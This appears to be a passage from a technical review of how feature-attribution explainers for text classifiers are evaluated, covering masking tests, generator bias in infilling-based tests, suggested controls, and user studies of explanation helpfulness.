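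Gradient norm ranks a token by how much the classifier's output changes when the token's embedding changes slightly. With the fine-tuned classifier, it does better than the other methods on both sets of film reviews, and leave-one-out is close behind. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its scores from random samples, does no better in these tests than ranking tokens at random.

For the instruction-tuned classifier on AG News, no explainer consistently beats a random order. The figures that appear to show KernelSHAP doing so with GPT-J as the generator, 37.2% against 39.2% for the random order, can't be right. Only 19% of the labels flipped with KernelSHAP's masks, so if the other 81% of the texts count as 50%, the average cannot be below 42.4%.

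The choice of generator made little difference to how the explainers ranked. With the instruction-tuned classifier, the three generators produced similar rankings, while the rankings from deletion and mask tokens correlated poorly with them. This strengthens the case for using a generator with such a classifier.

### How the 50% limit hides differences

If $r$ is the share of labels that flip and $m$ is the average share of tokens masked in those successful cases, the reported average is

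$$r\,m+(1-r)\times 50\%.$$

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also report the flip rates, so $m$ can be calculated. The table does this for the fine-tuned classifier on SST-2.

| Ranking | Labels flipped | Reported average | Average when the label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 67.5% | 33.5% | 25.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 56.5% | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| Gradient × input | 32.0% | 40.5% | 20.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 22.0% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
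| Integrated Gradients | 18.5% | 45.7% | 26.8% |
| Random order | 22.5% | 44.6% | 26.0% |

Gradient norm flips three times as many labels as KernelSHAP, but their reported averages are only 10.6 points apart. Values are capped at 50%, so a text that would have flipped at 60% counts the same as one that would never have flipped. A random order already averages 44.6%, so a ranking that never flipped a label would average only 5.4 points worse.

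The last column shows that successful edits were about equally large for all the rankings, so the explainers differed almost entirely in how often the label flipped. That column alone is a poor way to rank explainers, because a weak explainer succeeds mainly on texts that are easy to flip. The clearest way to report such a test is to give the share of labels flipped at 10%, 20% and so on up to 50%, which requires no assumption about the texts that never flipped.

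Raising the limit would not help much, because with most of a text masked, the generator can write a new review that fits the target label, and the ranking hardly matters. Even at 50%, a random order flips 22.5% of the labels, partly because the generator can put new evidence where there was none. If it replaces "film" with "disaster", the label may flip even though "film" had no influence on the original decision.

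### Why SHAP leads one test and matches chance in the other

The two studies used different versions of SHAP, which may explain why their SHAP results seem to contradict each other. The detector study used the Partition Explainer, which measures the effect of whole groups of neighbouring words. This suits the continuation test well because a rewritten ending is such a group. The other study used KernelSHAP, which hides random selections of tokens and fits a linear model to the results. Its scores are mostly noise when there are too few samples for the number of tokens.

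The way the scores were calculated may also have hurt KernelSHAP's results. To explain why the classifier preferred one label to the runner-up, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtract each word's score for the runner-up from its score for the predicted label. For KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not for the other explainers, they first rescale both lists of scores so that the squares in each add up to the same total. This can change the order of the words. Suppose two words score 0.8 and 0.6 for the predicted label and 0.1 and 0 for the runner-up. Plain subtraction gives 0.7 and 0.6, so the first word ranks higher. Rescaling turns the runner-up's scores into 1 and 0, and the differences become −0.2 and 0.6, so the second word ranks higher. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients are also the two explainers that did no better than a random order on SST-2 with the fine-tuned classifier. That may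 be a coincidence, and repeating the test without the rescaling would be an easy way to check.

The two tests also require different things from an explanation. An explainer can do well on the continuation test while ranking individual words poorly, because both $c_{\text{inter}}$ and $c_{\text{intra}}$ average over whole passages, which cancels much of the noise in the individual scores. Suppose every word in a 30-word ending should score 0.02, every word in a 70-word opening should score 0, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ending then has the higher average in about 97% of documents. But a single word from the ending outranks a single word from the opening only 61% of the time, so a list of the top 10% would contain many of the wrong words.

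The masking test suits explainers that, like gradient norm, measure how the output reacts to a change in a word. SHAP instead averages a word's effect over many incomplete versions of the text, and a word with a low average can still be the best one to replace. For example, exact SHAP ranks "not" above "bad" in "not bad", although replacing "bad" with "awful" would probably flip the label.

The classifiers also differ. The two detectors on which SHAP did best are RoBERTa models that judge style, while Gemma-2b judged opinions and news topics. To separate these causes, a tester could run both versions of SHAP through both tests on one classifier. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify film reviews would be small enough to do this with little compute. If the Partition Explainer beat a random order in the masking test and KernelSHAP did not, the version of SHAP would be the main cause. If both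 did best in the continuation test but neither beat a random order in the masking test, the results would differ because the tests measure different things.

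## How the language model can bias the test, and how to check

A generator makes edited text more natural, but it can also bias the results in favor of one explainer. The clearest evidence comes from explainers that contain a language model, because researchers have scored them both with and without a matching model in the test.

### Two explainers with BERT inside

Leave-one-out needs something to put in place of the missing word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, try every word that BERT considers reasonably likely in that position and average the classifier's output over them. For word $i$ of document $x$, the average is

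$$m_i=\sum_{w} p(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{i\to w}),$$

where $p(w\mid x_{\setminus i})$ is BERT's probability for word $w$ in the gap, $x_{i\to w}$ is the document with $w$ in the gap, and $f$ is the classifier's probability for the predicted label. The importance score is the fall in log-odds,

$$\log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}-\log_2\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}.$$

In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important. Replacing it with words BERT predicts changes the output much less on average. With "a", the probability is 0.977. With "not", it would fall to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001. The comma therefore gets a score close to zero.

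Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, use the same average in a method called OLM. They subtract probabilities instead of log-odds, so the score is $f(x)-m_i$, and they estimate $m_i$ from 100 random draws. To motivate the method, they consider a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting almost any word from a favourable review would flip the label, while deleting a word from an unfavourable one would change nothing. The scores would therefore reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar, regardless of what the words meant.

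One example in the OLM paper is the negative fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". OLM gives "forced" a high score, while deletion does not, presumably because the remaining words are negative enough to keep the label. BERT's replacements for "forced" include "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and each of these raises the classifier's probability of a positive label to nearly 1. The 16 most frequent replacements account for 43 of the 100 draws, and the probability of a negative label averages about 0.55 over them. The high score for "forced" therefore depends partly on BERT's tendency to suggest praise. If the generator suggested "stale" and "tired" instead, "forced" would get a score near zero with the same classifier.

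Harbecke and Alt compared OLM's scores with those from deletion but did not test which were more accurate. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on sentences judged for grammar. So the choice of replacement changes the explanation a great deal, most of all when the classifier judges the form of a text.

### A test that repeats the explainer's own edit

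Kim and colleagues tested their method, input marginalization, by replacing up to 20% of a review's words with words drawn from BERT, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotting the classifier's probability as it fell. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Input marginalization had an area of 0.497, compared with 0.517 for leave-one-out with an unknown-word token and 0.528 for leave-one-out with the padding symbol.

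Pham and colleagues noticed that BERT wrote the replacements in both the explainer and the test. They repeated the experiment, added an explainer that deletes words, and scored every explainer twice, once with BERT replacing the words and once with the words deleted.

| Data and language model | Edit in the test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | Replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
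| SST-2, BERT | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Replacement | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletion | 0.498 | 0.442 |

Each explainer gets the best score when the test edits text the same way the explainer does. This is partly true by construction, so these results are not evidence about which explanation is more faithful. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the word whose deletion lowers the probability most, so no other ranking can do better on the first step of a deletion test. Input marginalization has a similar advantage when BERT supplies the replacements.

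The size of the bias is easy to calculate. If $s(E,G)$ is the score of explainer $E$ in a test with editing method $G$, the bias is

$$\bigl[s(E_1,G_1)-s(E_2,G_1)\bigr]-\bigl[s(E_1,G_2)-s(E_2,G_2)\bigr],$$

which is zero if the editing method affects both explainers equally. For SST-2 with BERT it is −0.014 − 0.049, or −0.063. Input marginalization's lead under replacement was only 0.014, so the bias is more than four times as large as the advantage it seemed to prove. On e-SNLI the bias is −0.192.

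The RoBERTa rows show the same pattern, but they don't isolate the language model's effect. Leave-one-out's score under deletion involves no language model, but it still changed from 0.424 to 0.442, so something else must have differed between the runs. A more informative experiment would keep BERT in the explainer and use RoBERTa only in the test.

### Three checks without a matching edit

To avoid favouring either explainer, Pham and colleagues compared the two in three other ways. First, they removed the highest-ranked words from every training and test review and trained five new classifiers on the remaining text. If the ranking is good, the removed words are the useful ones, so the new classifiers should be less accurate. Because these classifiers were trained on incomplete text, their errors are also less likely to come from unfamiliar gaps.

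Deleting 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out's ranking, 76.2% with input marginalization's, and 89.2% with a random ranking. The difference between the two explainers was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was not significant in the other five comparisons, which removed more words or used BERT to fill the gaps. One significant result in six could easily be chance, so by this measure the two rankings are about equally good, and both are far better than random.

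The second check compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted. Leave-one-out matched the highlights better on all three datasets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.534 against 0.519 on film reviews and 0.232 against 0.093 on the MultiRC reading comprehension questions. As with LIME-LLM, agreement with people's highlights measures plausibility, so this is weaker evidence about faithfulness.

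For the third check, they gave the classifier's last layer random weights and explained the same texts again. There is no reason for the new classifier to rely on the same words, so the scores should change. On SST-2, 71% of leave-one-out's scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization. The average size of the change was 0.46 for leave-one-out and 0.31 for input marginalization. The sizes are more informative than the signs, because two unrelated sets of scores would disagree in sign about half the time. Input marginalization's explanations therefore seem to depend less on the classifier and more on something that stayed the same, most likely BERT.

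### Predictable words look unimportant

BERT's influence follows from the formula. Let $q$ be BERT's probability for the original word, and let $\bar f$ be the classifier's average output over all the other words, weighted by their probabilities. Then $m_i=q\,f(x)+(1-q)\,\bar f$, and OLM's score becomes

$$f(x)-m_i=(1-q)\,\bigl[f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr].$$

The factor $1-q$ does not depend on the classifier. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so OLM's score for that word cannot exceed 0.021, even if the classifier's decision depends on it.

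Input marginalization uses log-odds, which reduces the effect when the classifier is very confident. Suppose $f(x)$ is 0.999 and every other word would lower it to 0.001. If deleting the word also lowered it to 0.001, deletion would give a score of 19.9, while input marginalization gives about 4.5. The score shrinks by a factor of about four, compared with almost 50 for OLM. The word still scores much lower than it would if BERT could not guess it.

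Such words are common. Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and found that BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. When BERT was right, the average probability it gave the word was between 0.81 and 0.86. The problem grows with text length, since more context makes each word easier to guess. This fits the result on MultiRC, where the texts are longest and input marginalization found only 6% of the words that people had highlighted, compared with 29% for leave-one-out.

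It also weakens one of the results in favour of input marginalization. Kim and colleagues found that neutral words scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol, and took the lower score as a sign of accuracy. But many neutral words, such as "to" and "of", are easy to predict, so they would score low whether or not the classifier used them.

When a tester writes variants by infilling, any replacement will probably be odd in a gap where BERT is almost certain of the original word. Skipping gaps where BERT's probability for the original word is above about 0.9 would avoid the worst of these edits, but the tester would never test the most predictable words.

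### Where BERT's fills did help

Pham and colleagues also used BERT inside LIME, where it helped. LIME damages the text much more than leave-one-out does, so BERT has more to repair. They filled each gap with BERT's most likely word and repeated the retraining test. The table shows the accuracy of the new classifiers, and lower is better.

| Words removed | Deleted, LIME | Deleted, LIME with BERT | Filled by BERT, LIME | Filled by BERT, LIME with BERT |
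|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

LIME with BERT did better in all six comparisons, and in three more that used a version of BERT trained on film reviews. The columns for tests that delete words matter most, because those tests don't use BERT and so can't favour an explainer for using the same model.

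The largest gap, 6.6 points at 30%, is the least trustworthy. With LIME's ranking, accuracy rose as more words were removed, which shouldn't happen if the test only measures lost information. Removing the words that support each label may have left a new clue. If favourable reviews lose most of their praise, the remaining criticism can become a sign of a favourable review. The gains of 1.5 and 3.1 points at 10% and 20% are a safer estimate. Agreement with human highlights did not improve (F1 was 0.557 with BERT and 0.568 without).

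### Masks that damage every ranking

A test can be biased even if it doesn't use a generator. In another experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked tokens in each document and measured how far the detectors' accuracy fell on documents they had originally classified correctly. The average fall was 51.2 points for a random ranking, 50.4 for SHAP, 46.9 for LIME and 28.3 for Anchors.

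The experiment mostly shows that these detectors change their answers when any ten tokens are missing, though SHAP's result would look impressive without the random ranking. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh raise this doubt about deletion tests in general, asking whether they measure the importance of the chosen words or only the classifier's robustness to unnatural text. This experiment seems closer to measuring robustness. It may also have put Anchors at a disadvantage, because it hides words with mask tokens, as LIME and SHAP do, while Anchors rewrites them. But a smaller fall for Anchors is not surprising anyway, since it doesn't try to find the words with the largest effect.

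Replacing the ten tokens with fluent text would probably do less damage when the tokens are chosen at random, making a good ranking easier to distinguish from a random one. The tester would then have to make sure that no explainer used the same generator.

### Style, family resemblance and shortcuts

For a detector of machine-generated text, the generator's style is itself evidence about the label. The continuity comparison leaves out the words that T5 wrote, but they can still affect the scores of neighbouring words. If a detector responds to how well an original word fits with a word from T5, SHAP divides that joint effect between them, so the change in the original word's score reflects the detector's behaviour rather than a fault in the explanation.

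The effect is probably larger in the pairs with flipped labels. Many of them join a ChatGPT opening to an OPT ending, so they partly test whether an explainer detects a mid-text change of author, which ordinary documents seldom contain. An explainer could do well on these pairs and still explain poorly why a detector labels a complete ChatGPT answer as machine-written.

An explainer may also benefit from using a language model similar to the classifier. Anchors generated its variants with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, and two of the three detectors are RoBERTa models. Text that DistilRoBERTa rates as likely should be fairly ordinary input for those two detectors, while LIME and SHAP gave them text with mask tokens. If this helped Anchors, it didn't help much, since Anchors still had the lowest average continuity. The risk of bias is greater when the explainer uses a model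 similar to the one that generates the test's edits. For example, a tester should not evaluate LIME-LLM on edits by Claude if Claude also writes the fills for its explanations.

A search for label flips can introduce a different bias, because it keeps any edit that flips the label. With the classifier that Harbecke and Alt describe, a poor generator could flip almost any favourable review by breaking its grammar, but hardly any unfavourable one. Most of the pairs would then depend on the same shortcut, and an explainer's average score would mainly reflect how it handles that shortcut. It is still worth testing whether an explainer handles such flips correctly, but 100 of them would mostly repeat one case. Reading a few dozen of the edited documents should reveal the problem.

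### Controls for a generated test

| Control | What the tester does | Bias it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Runs random importance scores through the same test | The edits produce the result whatever the ranking |
| Second generator | Repeats the edits with a model from another family | An explainer gains from resembling the generator |
| Randomised classifier | Explains the same documents after giving the last layer random weights | The scores come from the text or the generator, not the classifier |
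| Varied positions | Edits the beginning, middle and end | An explainer favours certain positions |
| Edit without a generator | Uses a synonym list or a passage written by a person | The classifier reacts to the generator's style |

Random scores cost almost nothing and belong in every test, in the same format as the explanations.

The second generator should differ from the first in more than name. Wang and colleagues, in their study of judges for edited text, distinguish identical models, models from the same family, and models with the same architecture and size where one has been trained further on a third model's output. Models related in any of these ways can share tendencies. T5 and BERT come from the same company but were trained on different tasks, so they are a reasonable pair for one-word edits. If the ranking of the explainers changes with the generator, the tester should report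 both rankings rather than average them.

Randomising the classifier's weights exposes explainers whose output doesn't depend on the classifier, such as one that always picks the first word. This can't be done with a commercial detector, because testers have no access to its weights, or with DetectGPT, which has no classification layer to randomise. Testers can instead explain the same documents for two detectors that disagree and check that the explanations differ.

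Varying the position matters because explainers can have position biases that the text doesn't justify. *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports tests of six explainers on classifiers trained on natural text and on artificial sequences of full stops and commas. A simple gradient method was strongly biased toward the first position in the artificial sequences. With the older of the two BERT-type classifiers, the biases were mostly toward the end of the input, where continuation puts every edit.

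For the detector study, a tester could easily make edits without a generator, because the collection contains human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The tester could replace the end of a ChatGPT answer with the end of the matching human answer. If SHAP still gave the new ending the most weight, its success would not depend on OPT's style. The joins would sometimes be awkward, but the existing pairs have a different weakness.

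### Asking people to predict the classifier

People can check an explanation without relying on an agreement score. If an explanation shows what the classifier uses, a reader should be able to predict the classifier's output better with the explanation than without it.

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output on edited inputs. Students saw an input, its true label, the classifier's prediction and an edited version, and predicted the classifier's label for the edited version. They then repeated the items with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits changed the classifier's label, so always answering "no change" would have scored 50%. The classifier's predictions were also split equally between correct and incorrect, so knowing the true label didn't help.

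Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63% of the time. The table gives the change afterwards, for film reviews and income records combined.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.3 points | 0.31 |
| Anchors | +5.7 points | 0.14 |
| Path to a flipped label | +2.5 points | 0.67 |
| Prototype | +9.5 points | 0.03 |
| All four combined | +7.4 points | 0.12 |

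Only the prototype method had a statistically significant effect, and with five comparisons there is about a 15% chance of a result that strong by luck. Unlike the other methods, it replaces the classifier with one that compares each input with stored examples, so it cannot explain a classifier already in use. On film reviews alone, including a second test with new, unedited reviews, no method changed accuracy by more than four points. The study had only 32 students, and its margins of error were often around ten points, so it could have missed modest benefits.

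The edits may have made the task unnecessarily hard. In one case, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after readers saw the explanations. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive label, which readers could not use to predict the label of a review without that word. LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04. But the edited sentence is close to nonsense, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real review would use such wording. A modern generator could write better edits, so the study would be worth repeating with one.

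### The detector study's user test

Schoenegger and colleagues used no edited text in their user study, so the generator cannot have influenced it. They recruited 36 computer science students, each of whom saw one detector and one explainer. Participants looked at one set of documents with the detector's decisions, then predicted its decisions on a second set. After seeing explanations for the first set, they predicted the decisions on the second set again. To make the task feasible, the researchers matched each test document with an explained document that had a similar explanation.

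| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | p-value | "I understand why" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −13.1% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.7% | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +3.1% | 0.551 | 3.06 |

LIME made people worse at predicting the detector's output, yet they rated it highest on all three questions about usefulness. SHAP led the continuity and contrastivity tests by a wide margin, but it improved people's predictions by only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

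The design implies 12 participants and 216 predictions per explainer. By that count, LIME users gave 21 fewer correct answers the second time, and SHAP users gave five more. The statistical test treats the 216 predictions as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence against LIME is somewhat weaker than p = 0.006 suggests. However, accuracy fell with all three detectors, so a single confused participant is an unlikely cause.

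The study also had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so practice or fatigue could have changed everyone's accuracy. These effects should have been about equal across the three groups, so comparing the explainers is fairer than relying on any one group's change in accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that LIME did worse partly because it showed only ten words while SHAP scored the whole document. Showing another group only SHAP's top ten words would test this.

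### Predicting answers to questions

More recent studies apply a similar design to language models that answer questions. They mostly test explanations written in sentences, so their results don't transfer directly to importance scores for a text classifier. But they show how much the choice of test questions can matter.

The approach goes back to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), in which language models wrote follow-up questions from each explanation and people inferred the answers that the explanation implied. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because pork is uncommon there, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find. On yes/no questions, GPT-4 and its predecessor gave the implied answer only about 80% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation was unrelated to how well it predicted the answers,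 much as with LIME's ratings.

The generator also affects this result because it writes the questions to suit the explanation. Even so, people could infer the answers to only 53% to 59% of the yes/no questions, and the accuracy figure excludes the rest. An explanation that covers very few cases can therefore score well, so Chen and colleagues separately measure the variety of the included questions.

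Hong and Roth compared seven ways of making the follow-up questions. Three used language models with an open prompt, and four made a controlled change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a background fact. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of 28 participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change ranged from −2 to +1 points on the open-prompt questions and from +2 to +6 on the controlled ones. With 100 questions of each type, differences of this size could be chance. The participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

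Explanations appeared far more helpful when language models replaced the human participants as judges. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A language model is therefore a doubtful substitute for people in this test, at least with the judges available to that study.

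*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) avoided generated questions by drawing both the original and the follow-up from a collection of existing questions about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted the answers of three smaller models. Naming the word that a SHAP-like explainer ranked most important changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points. Quoting the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, and showing the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24.

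Much of that last gain came from information about the passage. When the judge saw Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models, its accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama itself. So about three quarters of the gain did not depend on whose reasoning the judge saw. Studies of classifiers could use the same control by showing some participants an explanation of a different classifier's decision on the same document. If that explanation helped just as much, participants would be learning about the task rather than the classifier.
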